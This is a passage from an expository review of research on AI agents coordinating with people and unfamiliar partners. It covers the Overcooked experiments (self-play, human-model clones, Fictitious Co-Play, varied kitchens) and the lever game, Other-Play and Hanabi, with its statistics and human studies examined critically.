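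The planner paired with a copy of itself did better than the self-play networks, but with the proxy it scored far below the gold standard, in this test a planner that knew exactly what the proxy would do. This is strong evidence that the partner model caused the drop, since both planners were competent. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the proxy's mistakes, because the coupled planner also expects its partner to choose the same plan when several are equally good. The test was also small, because planning required so much computation that the researchers ran it in only two layouts, for 100 steps at a time, and multiplied the scores by four.

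Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, later varied only the partner's assumed skill. Their agent is given a number for how rational its partner is, from 0 for random play to 10 for optimal play. When a soup is ready in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent given a 10 leaves the delivery to its partner and goes to fill the other pot, while an agent given a 0 fetches a dish and delivers the soup itself. In Counter Circuit, small errors in this number had little effect on the score, but a large overestimate lowered the score considerably, much as in the two-branch game tree.

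Replacing a false assumption with a roughly correct one didn't help the planner. When Carroll and colleagues gave it the training clone as its partner model and paired it with the proxy, it often scored little or nothing. To keep the computation manageable, they had made every player deterministic, so that each always took its most likely action. Suppose the planner and the proxy are face to face in a narrow passage, and the clone predicts that the partner will step aside. The planner walks forward, but the proxy doesn't move. Nothing in the kitchen has changed, so the planner makes the same prediction and the same move again. Without randomness, nothing could break these loops, and they often lasted for the rest of the game.

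The clone-trained agent avoided this problem, although its model was equally imperfect. During training, its clone partner chose moves at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the agent encountered many moves other than the most likely ones. A planner that relies on one predicted move at each step gets no such practice, and a single wrong prediction can make it lose the game.

### Sixty people

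To test the agents with real people, the researchers recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers aged 20 to 59. Each worker played all five layouts with only one agent: the self-play agent, the population agent or the clone-trained agent. This between-subjects design meant that nobody could carry habits over from one agent to another. Everyone played the layouts in the same order, so differences between layouts may partly reflect practice.

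The clone-trained agent earned more than both other agents in three of the five layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Agent type had a significant effect on earnings across all the layouts (analysis of variance, $F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$). If the three agents were equally good, an $F$ this large would occur in about two of every thousand studies. The clone-trained agent was significantly better than the self-play agent ($p = .01$) and the population agent ($p < .01$) after correction for multiple comparisons. In some layouts, people also earned significantly more with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people earned together.

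The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the evidence for it has other weaknesses. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' submission noticed that the error bars were clearly apart in only two layouts. The 224 in the formula also implies that the test counted games rather than people. One person's five games are likely to be similar, so the test probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

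The researchers also removed 41 games after looking through the data. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people wandered about, watched the agent or blocked its way, perhaps because they knew it was a program and wanted to test its limits. The exclusions were spread fairly evenly over the three agents (11 games with the self-play agent and 15 with each of the others), so they don't look like an attempt to favour one of them. But with the uncooperative games put back, the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance, at $p = .06$, though it still beat the population agent. The overall test became $F(2,250) = 4.10$, for which the researchers report $p < .01$, but the figures work out at about .018.

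The researchers also used these games to test each model's expectations about people directly, rather than through game scores. For each move a person made, they took the probability $q$ that the model had given it and calculated $-\ln q$. The average of these values is called cross-entropy loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a thousand gives 6.9. The researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to that value, which helped the self-play and population agents most, because they were most often confident and wrong. Even so, both had false expectations about people and predicted their moves poorly, while the two clones predicted them decently.

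### The wrong pot and the blocked corridor

Carroll and colleagues watched games with the proxy and with people, and described some of the failures behind these scores. They didn't count how often each failure occurred, and they called their explanations speculative.

The self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot. This works with a copy, which does the same, but people use both pots. In a typical failure, the agent waits for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot, as its copy would have done, while the person is busy carrying onions to the bottom pot. The agent keeps waiting because nothing in its training would have taught it that a partner might be working elsewhere. Using both pots is a sensible plan, so the failure came from the assumption that the partner would behave like the agent. The clone-trained agent had practised with a clone that used both pots,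 and it learned to use either one as the situation required.

In Coordination Ring, the cooks can go round clockwise or anticlockwise, and either direction works if both choose it. The self-play and population agents usually settled on one direction for each part of the task, so two copies rarely met head-on. A person has no fixed preference and may come the other way. The two then block each other, and because the agent sees almost the same situation at each step, it keeps trying to walk forward until the person gives way.

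The clone-trained agent didn't always give way either. It had learned to lead when it was carrying a dish to collect a soup, and kept to the shorter path even with a person standing in it. When it was bringing onions to the pots, it had learned to follow, and tended to choose the route that suited the person's direction.

### People adapted, but the human model could not

In Cramped Room, a self-play agent that has just picked up a soup goes right and then down to the serving counter. If a person standing in the top right corner blocks this path, the agent keeps trying it, even though going down and then right would be better. People noticed this during the game and learned to stay out of the corner. The proxy couldn't adapt in this way because its behaviour doesn't change during the game.

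The researchers suspected that the gap between agents was smaller with real people than with the proxy because people watched the program and changed how they played. Agents with rigid habits gain most from a partner who works around them, and the clone-trained agent had fewer such habits. If the researchers were right, people made up for part of the failure themselves. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because the researchers improved the agents' training settings after the study with people, then updated the simulations without repeating that study.

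The clone also never learned from its partner, so the agent trained with it couldn't learn to take advantage of a person who did. The researchers suggested human models that remember earlier play, and agents that hold several human models and pick the most likely one during a game. They also proposed recording new games between people and the current agent, and retraining the human model on those. These games would show how people react to the agent, which recordings of two people playing together can't, but new ones would be needed each time the agent changed. Training with clones already required separate recordings, clones and agents for every layout. It also helped least in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people.

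### Was it the human data or just more variety?

The clone behaves more randomly than a trained agent does. An agent that practises with it will find onions left in odd places and its partner in unexpected corners, and may become better at handling surprises. It might have gained just as much from an equally erratic partner that did not behave like a person. If so, the self-play agent's main problem was that it had seen too few kinds of situation.

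Carroll and colleagues raised this explanation and thought it unlikely for two reasons. First, population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, yet the population agent also failed with people. This is weak evidence about the effects of variety, because the population had only three agents, and they had learned together. Second, the planner can handle any state of the kitchen and still did badly with the proxy. This is better evidence, and it shows that a false partner model is enough to cause a failure. It doesn't show that the clone-trained agent improved because its training partner was humanlike, and a planner with a humanlike but inexact model also did badly.

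The researchers accepted that reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance. They wanted to train one agent on arbitrary layouts instead of a separate agent for each. Such an agent couldn't rely on habits like always using the top pot, and might have to learn the more general ways of coordinating that people use. Later Overcooked experiments tested this possibility.

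## Later Overcooked experiments: is the partner assumption to blame?

The self-play agents of 2019 may have failed with people because they expected the wrong partner, or because they had practised in too few situations. These explanations are hard to separate because a partner who behaves unexpectedly also creates unfamiliar situations. If an agent freezes when a person leaves a plate on an odd counter, it may be waiting for its partner to use the plate, or it may never have seen a plate there.

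Later researchers varied either the agent's training partners or the situations it trained in. An agent that trains with many partners in one kitchen learns to expect different kinds of behaviour, but it also sees more situations. An agent that trains only with a copy of itself, in many kitchens or from many starting points, also sees more situations, but its partner still behaves like it does.

### Many partners in one kitchen

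Strouse and colleagues changed the partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. They train 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's initial weights. The researchers save each network at regular intervals and keep three versions: the untrained one, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished one.
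2. They freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool.

Different seeds produce different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise in Coordination Ring. The saved versions stand in for less skilled partners, and they need no extra training because every agent passes through these stages. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adjust to them. Its network also has a memory, so it can respond to what a partner did earlier in the game.

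To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers changed the pool and counted soups delivered per game, averaged over the five layouts.

| Training partners | With the human proxy | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three versions of each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents, finished versions only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 agents of varied network designs, finished versions only | 7.0 | 3.2 |
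| 4 agents, three versions of each | 8.4 | not reported |

Training with twelve partners of mixed skill prepared the agent for the human proxy much better than training with 32 experts did. Assuming competent partners therefore seems to have hurt the agent more than training on too few conventions. But clumsy partners also leave onions and plates in unusual places, so the agent may also have improved because it trained in more varied situations.

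Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people to each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents ($p < .001$ for each comparison). Participants earned an average bonus of 6.74 dollars at ten cents per soup, or between three and four soups a game across all the agents. They also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the clone-trained one ($p = .047$).

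That agent was a weaker baseline than the one from 2019. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per layout and split them between two clones, so each clone learned from less than half as many games as in 2019. The result shows that an agent can learn to work with people without any human data, but good human data might still help.

The new agent also avoided the 2019 mistake of waiting at one pot while the person filled the other. It divided its work between the two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. But a partner who uses the second pot teaches an agent both that partners do this and what a kitchen with a half-filled second pot looks like.

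All 96 partners had learned, or were learning, to maximise the score. A person may have other preferences, such as carrying onions and leaving the plates to someone else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) therefore gave each training partner a hidden reward that put random weights on events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. When paired with clones, hand-written partners and people, an agent trained with a pool of such partners scored higher than agents trained by earlier methods, and the people rated it the most helpful. This is evidence that partners can be too uniform in their aims as well as in their skill, but again the kitchen stayed the same and the situations changed along with the partners.

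### New situations with the same partner

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) kept the partner the same and changed the situations. They first built a small game in which conventions cannot clash. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

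Bob never needs to know which button Alice prefers. But when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and swapped partners, the new pairs did badly because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone. Someone who saw only the swapped pairs' scores might have blamed incompatible conventions.

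They then looked for the same problem in Overcooked:

1. They took ten separate agents, let every pair play together, and saved every tenth state of these games.
2. They trained each agent with its own copy, but started each game from one of the saved states.
3. They repeated this ten times during training, while keeping the total amount of practice the same as in ordinary self-play.

Each agent trained only with a copy of itself, starting from positions that other pairs had reached. The table gives average scores with copies and in cross-play.

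| Layout | Ordinary starts: copies | Ordinary starts: cross-play | Mixed starts: copies | Mixed starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and nearly matched self-play scores in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the gap between self-play and cross-play came mostly from poor state coverage: the agents had trained in too few of the situations they would meet. If the agents' plans had been incompatible, training with a copy from new positions should not have helped this much.

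Gaps of 71 and 44 points remained in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, about a quarter of what copies scored there. Cooks can circulate in either direction in these two layouts, so some of the remaining loss may come from real clashes of convention. The test was also generous, because the starting states came from games among the ten agents that would later play together. The agents had therefore practised the situations they would face, and practising from the same set of states may even have led them to the same habits.

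These scores come from programs playing with programs, and cross-play can miss problems that people cause. In Cramped Room, even ordinary self-play agents worked almost perfectly with one another. But when Gessler and colleagues played that layout with the agents released after the 2019 study, they could stop the agents from making progress by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. They could still have carried out every step of the recipe, so the failure seems to have come more from an unfamiliar situation than from a clash of plans.

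### Kitchens that require a shared understanding

Because both cooks can see everything in the original game, Gessler and colleagues argue that it is a poor test of coordination. Their new version, OvercookedV2, has several ingredients and a recipe that changes from game to game. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and in the new layouts only one of them can see the recipe. The researchers designed three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a harder form:

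- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the partner, but this costs points. Pairs trained by self-play save the points by inventing a private signal, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button. The cooks find out whether each soup they deliver is correct, and must use this feedback to agree on signals during the game.
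- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredient into the pot.

Mixed starting states helped much less here. In the simple Grounded Coordination layout, self-play agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 in cross-play. Mixed starts raised the cross-play score only to −17, and in the harder form the score didn't improve. The main exception was the simple Demo Cook layout, where the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112, perhaps because an ingredient in the pot is a clue that a newcomer can understand. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in four of the six layouts, but its highest average was 46.

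Different partners may mean different things by an onion on the counter, even when the sight is familiar to the agent. An agent that can't learn what its current partner means by it can't choose the right soup. Trained networks can therefore fail because of a false partner model even after practising widely. But the researchers built these kitchens to produce that failure, so the scores don't measure how often it occurred in 2019.

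### One partner, a vast number of kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, 2025) ran the kind of test that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, training a single agent for many layouts. The agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in kitchens that a program generates by placing pots, plates, onions and counters at random. The program can make up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens.

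A simpler game helps explain why this might prepare an agent for new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, an agent can learn to go up every time, and will fail with a partner who has learned the same. If the squares and starting positions change from game to game, a fixed sequence of moves no longer works. Jha and colleagues trained agents this way, then tested them with unfamiliar partners in an arrangement they had never seen. The agents scored 0.931 on a normalised scale, where an agent that responded perfectly to whichever plan its partner followed would have scored 0.955.

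In Overcooked, every method received three billion steps of training. The cross-environment agents never trained on the five standard layouts, but in cross-play there they scored higher on average than self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents trained on those layouts. The layouts weren't entirely new to the cross-environment agents, because the generator reuses their wall patterns. On 100 new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero.

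Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. People scored higher with the cross-environment agent than with Fictitious Co-Play ($p < .001$), but lower than with E3T, which had the advantage of practising in the test kitchens. E3T adds random moves to the partner's play during self-play and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do.

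The cross-environment agent did better in people's ratings than in its scores. People rated it best on seven measures of cooperation, including how well it adapted and how little it frustrated them, and it had the fewest collisions. The researchers suspect that it had learned a general habit of getting out of the way, which works in almost any kitchen. This habit may also explain its lower score, since an agent that gives way to a person with a poor plan helps carry out that plan.

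This is the strongest evidence from people for the state-coverage explanation, because the agent's only training partner was its own copy. It doesn't show that varied kitchens are always better than varied partners, and newer results cast doubt on that. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, reran the earlier methods alongside a new one of their own. Their preprint gives these average cross-play scores:

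| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play beat cross-environment training on three of the four layouts with only a hundredth of the training steps. Even ordinary self-play scores differ between laboratories. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues measured a cross-play score of 10, while Gessler and colleagues had measured 138 with a similar learning algorithm. Implementation details evidently matter a great deal, so a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

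State blocking keeps the kitchen fixed and makes the partners more varied. During training, a partner loses points whenever the game comes close to a chosen state, so it has to find another way of making soup. Penalising different states produces partners with different habits, and the final agent trains with these partners as well as with copies of itself. When Kang and colleagues left out the penalised partners in Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38, close to the score for plain self-play.

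They also tested the method in a game where four agents must each go to a different goal, which allows 24 possible assignments. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with strangers, while agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957. Both results show that training with varied partners can solve problems that remain after practice with a copy in one environment. But we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from better expectations and how much from the new situations those partners created.

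Forty people played one-minute games with the agents without knowing which method had produced each one. Agents produced by state blocking scored highest on all five layouts, had the fewest collisions with people per soup, and got the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. However, the researchers had tuned state blocking, their own method, separately for each environment, which may have widened its lead.

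### Optimality as a first guess

The assumption that people act optimally can also be a useful starting point for a partner model, if data can correct it. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan start by assuming that people usually follow good policies but may have consistent suboptimal habits.

Suppose someone can walk to work by three routes worth 4, 5 and 1 points, and has taken the 4-point route four days running. The standard Boltzmann-rational model treats each day's choice as a separate, slightly noisy attempt to pick the best route, so it still gives the 5-point route a 72 per cent chance on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies. Better policies start with higher probabilities, and Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward those that fit the person's past choices. After the four days, their model gives the 4-point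 route a 73 per cent chance on the fifth.

They tested the new model on recordings of real people playing three Overcooked layouts. The self-play and Boltzmann-rational models predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a clone trained on recorded games in the same kitchen. The new model used only the earlier moves of the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. It requires knowing the person's goal, which is easy in a game with a fixed score.

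Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to work with partners drawn from this model. These agents consistently did better with a human proxy than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners. Surprisingly, giving the agents a memory of the partner's earlier moves made little difference. The agents seem to have benefited mainly from practising with many fairly good policies, as in Fictitious Co-Play, rather than from working out which one their partner was following. Laidlaw and Dragan thought that agents with memory might be harder to train.

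Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) used the same starting assumption to build better clones in *Optimal Behavior Prior*. A clone's network normally starts with random weights, so it has to use scarce human data just to learn that soup needs onions. They instead started it with the weights of a self-play agent trained across many kitchens, then fitted it to records of human play. The clone could then use the records to learn how people differ from a good player.

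Yang and colleagues simulated the person with a model fitted partly to real data, and trained the clones on 20 of its games, each in a different kitchen. In five new kitchens, clones with the head start delivered soups and scored much closer to the simulated person, while clones that started from random weights never delivered any. They don't report how many games the head start saves, but the 2019 clones needed several games from every layout, as well as hand-picked features.

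Both kinds of clone predicted the simulated person's moves about equally well, which suggests that prediction scores can mislead. People in Overcooked wait on roughly 55 per cent of steps, and a clone can predict well by expecting them to wait even more often. Self-play agents never wait, which probably explains part of why they predict people so badly, and Yang and colleagues found little difference in strategy between these agents and people.

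### What a wider range of practice leaves unsolved

Yang and colleagues' agents allow a cleaner comparison than the studies with people, because they all trained across the same range of kitchens and only their partners differed. Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated person in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes by slim margins. They kept out of the simulated person's way, while the self-play agents often forced it to change course. A better partner model therefore still helped agents that had practiced in many kitchens, but not by much. Training with a bad partner model was worse than using none, since agents trained with the clones that never finished a soup scored lower than plain self-play agents.

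This fits the programs-only results. Across the three layouts where Gessler and colleagues found a large gap between playing with copies and playing with strangers, mixed starting states closed 160 points of the 283-point gap without any change of partner. Too narrow a range of practice is probably the larger cause of failure for trained networks in the original kitchens. It can't be the only cause, since the 2019 planner also failed, even though no state was unfamiliar to it.

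The partner assumption is itself partly responsible for the narrow practice. A self-play agent never sees a plate on an odd counter because its partner is a copy of itself and never puts one there. If the state of the kitchen is enough to determine the right response, the agent can learn it with any partner who creates the situation, or with no partner if the game starts in that situation. But the agent also has to know something about its partner if the right response depends on what the partner will do next or what the partner meant by leaving an onion on the counter.

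## Levers and Hanabi: independently trained agents with incompatible conventions

Hu and colleagues isolated the problem of incompatible conventions in a game with only one situation, so clumsy play or unfamiliar states can't explain a failure. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing or hearing each other. They share a reward if they pull the same lever and get nothing otherwise.

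### Nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9

If every lever is worth 1, the strangers can do no better than choose at random and match one time in ten. In a variant of the game, one lever is worth only 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers. Early in training, the agent by chance pulls one lever, say the fourth, slightly more often than the rest. Its partner is a copy with the same slight preference, so the fourth lever earns a reward slightly more often, and training strengthens the preference until both copies always pull it. They score 1.0, the highest possible reward. Another training run, with a different random start, may end on the seventh lever. Each agent acts as if its partner will make the same choice, which was true of every partner it trained with. Two agents from separate runs have a one-in-nine chance of having learned the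 same lever, so their expected reward is 0.11.

Only one lever pays 0.9, so two strangers can both choose it without any agreement. They would then earn about eight times what they would expect from picking among the higher-paying levers. But a method that maximises a team's own score will never choose the 0.9 lever. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed completely with strangers. Agents trained with their new method, Other-Play, earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

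The levers have no names or positions that both players can see. If they were numbered, two people might well both pull number 1, just as Schelling's respondents chose noon. Hu and colleagues excluded such clues on purpose, so the players have only the game's structure to go on.

Whether the 0.9 lever is a good choice still depends on the partner. Suppose the partner pulls it with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. Pulling it is better than pulling one of the nine when

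$$0.9r > \frac{1-r}{9}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > \frac{1}{9.1} \approx 0.11.$$

So a modest chance that the partner has reasoned the same way is enough. But if all the possible partners come from self-play, $r$ is zero and the 0.9 lever pays nothing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent trained as the best response to a pool of self-play agents would choose at random among the other nine levers.

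### Training with a relabelled copy

Other-Play relies on the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game's states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. Imagine a robot that has to reach the centre of a square room. If we mirror the room from left to right and also swap the robot's "left" and "right" commands, the task is exactly the same. Formally, a relabelling $\phi$ is a symmetry if it preserves the probability of every change of state, every reward and the probability of every observation:

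$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$
$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s),$$
$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a), i) = O(o \mid s, a, i).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a move, $a$ is the players' joint action, and $o$ is what player $i$ observes. The lever game has 362,880 symmetries, one for each way of rearranging the nine good levers. No symmetry can swap the 0.9 lever with another, because that would change a reward.

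Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the expected score when the two players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Other-Play looks for the pair that scores highest on average when the partner's policy undergoes a random relabelling, with every symmetry in the set $\Phi$ equally likely:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi} \; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

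If an agent always pulls the fourth lever, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so this policy scores 1/9. Always pulling the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, because no relabelling moves that lever. In practice, the training program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every game, so the agent can no longer count on its partner to share habits that depend on labels. This weakens the similarity assumption without removing it, because the agent still expects its partner to follow the same policy up to a relabelling.

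### Why two designers should both choose it

Hu and colleagues argue that if two designers cannot share labels, Other-Play is the best learning rule for both to use. The proof has three steps:

1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\psi(\pi^1), \psi\phi(\pi^2))$ for any symmetries $\phi$ and $\psi$.
2. If $\phi$ is a random symmetry with all symmetries equally likely, then so is $\psi\phi$, whatever $\psi$ is. The Other-Play score of a policy is therefore the score of two players who each relabel it at random and independently.
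3. Two designers without shared labels are in just this position. Their learning rule has no grounds for preferring one version of a policy to a relabelled version, so it must produce all versions equally often. When both use the same rule, they get the Other-Play score of whatever policy it produces, and Other-Play produces the policy for which this score is highest.

Hu and colleagues add that neither designer can gain by being the only one to switch rules. In the lever game, for example, a player whose partner pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing for pulling any other lever.

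### Hanabi and its private codes

Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50. Each of the five colours has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card in the piles, so the maximum is 25.

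On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- They can give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in the partner's hand that match it.
- They can discard a card, which wins back a token.
- They can play a card. If it doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses one of its three lives.

The game ends when the piles are complete, when the team has lost all three lives, or when each player has taken one more turn after the deck runs out.

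Hints are scarce, so a team does better if each one conveys more than its literal meaning. A hint that three cards are blue might also mean, by convention, that the partner should play the newest of them. Self-play agents develop many such codes, which can be arbitrary. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The partner then plays a card that the hint was never about. If that card doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and three such mistakes end the game.

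This code depends on a particular colour. The five colours are interchangeable, so relabelling them in any of the 120 possible ways doesn't change the game. Hu and colleagues used these relabellings as their set of symmetries. During Other-Play training, a hint that one agent sees as red may reach its partner as green in one game and yellow in the next, so a code tied to red is useless. The resulting agents tended to use colour hints to tell the partner to save a card, or to narrow down what a later number hint meant. Experienced players don't usually do this, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand.

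Other-Play still allows some codes. If *every* colour hint means "play your fifth card", reshuffling the colours makes no difference, and one of the Other-Play agents had learned this code. Codes based on numbers are also possible because the numbers aren't interchangeable, since piles have to start with a 1 and each colour has only one 5.

### Scores with copies and with strangers

The baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Some agents also trained on an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard, or neither yet. For each method, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

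| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. The baseline agents all played excellently with their own copies, but lost nearly nine tenths of their score with partners they had not trained with. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which introduced the game as a test for artificial intelligence, had reported a similar collapse, in which mixed teams of learning agents scored barely above zero.

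The auxiliary task raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did, even though the task has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what hints literally show about the cards. If so, many of the harmful codes were ones that reshuffling colours does not remove. Other-Play worked best with the simplest networks, whose agents cooperated almost perfectly. More complex networks produced different strategies and lower cross-play scores.

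A good cross-play score can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, and pairs with one member from each scored about 20 points. But the two populations gave colour hints very different meanings and scored well together mainly because they seldom used those hints. The researchers found these agents hard to play with. Agents they trained by level-k reasoning never reached 7 points in cross-play.

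### Twenty people from a board game club

To see whether the results carried over to people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order, without being told anything about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent had luckier cards.

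People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and in 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Teams that lost all their lives kept the points they had. When the two agents' teams played the same deck, the Other-Play team scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times ($p = .004$).

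This test used a published self-play agent that scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but only 9.15 with people. Agents with the same algorithm and network design evidently have much in common that they don't share with people, so cross-play between them overstates how well they will do with a person.

The score of 15.75 looks better next to the average of 17 that *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports for pairs of people on the website Hanab.live. The comparison is rough because those games involved different people and different decks. *The Hanabi Challenge* also warns that online players often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records.

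### A partner who learned differently

The proof supports using Other-Play when the partner's designer also uses it, and the cross-play table pairs agents trained by the same method, so neither covers a partner who learned in some other way. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) raise this objection about human partners in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review the game together afterwards. An experienced player therefore expects certain conventions, and an agent that has learned to avoid arbitrary codes may know none of them.

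To test how people respond to such an agent, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The participants didn't know which was which, and the order varied. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly ($p = .709$). Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, which suggests that people were adapting as they played.

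Participants' opinions of the agents differed far more than their scores. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, felt they understood it better and even thought it was the better Hanabi player. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent all gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot. After several ignored hints, another participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

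The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. They also point out that experience correlated significantly with higher scores only in games with SmartBot, but this is weak support because the two correlations were close (0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play).

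According to *The Hanabi Challenge*, SmartBot also assumes that its partners are similar, because it tracks what everyone knows as if all the players followed its own rules. People may have found it easier to work with because programmers often base such rules on how people play. Assuming that a partner is similar does little harm if the assumption is true.

The preference for SmartBot may not be robust. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 241 people, found that participants rated Other-Play and SmartBot about equally. They gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which teaches an agent to read hints without relying on conventions.

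### When Other-Play agents disagree with each other

Two designers who both use Other-Play can still produce incompatible agents. The proof assumes that only one policy and its relabelled versions get the highest score, and Treutlein and colleagues found a simple game where this is false. Two players each pull one of two levers, see what the other did, and then pull again. In each round they get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't.

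In the first round they can only choose at random, and they match half the time. If they didn't match, they choose at random again. If they did, they have something in common to build on, and there are two good ways to use it. Both can repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. Either plan guarantees a match in the second round after a match in the first, so each is worth

$$0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

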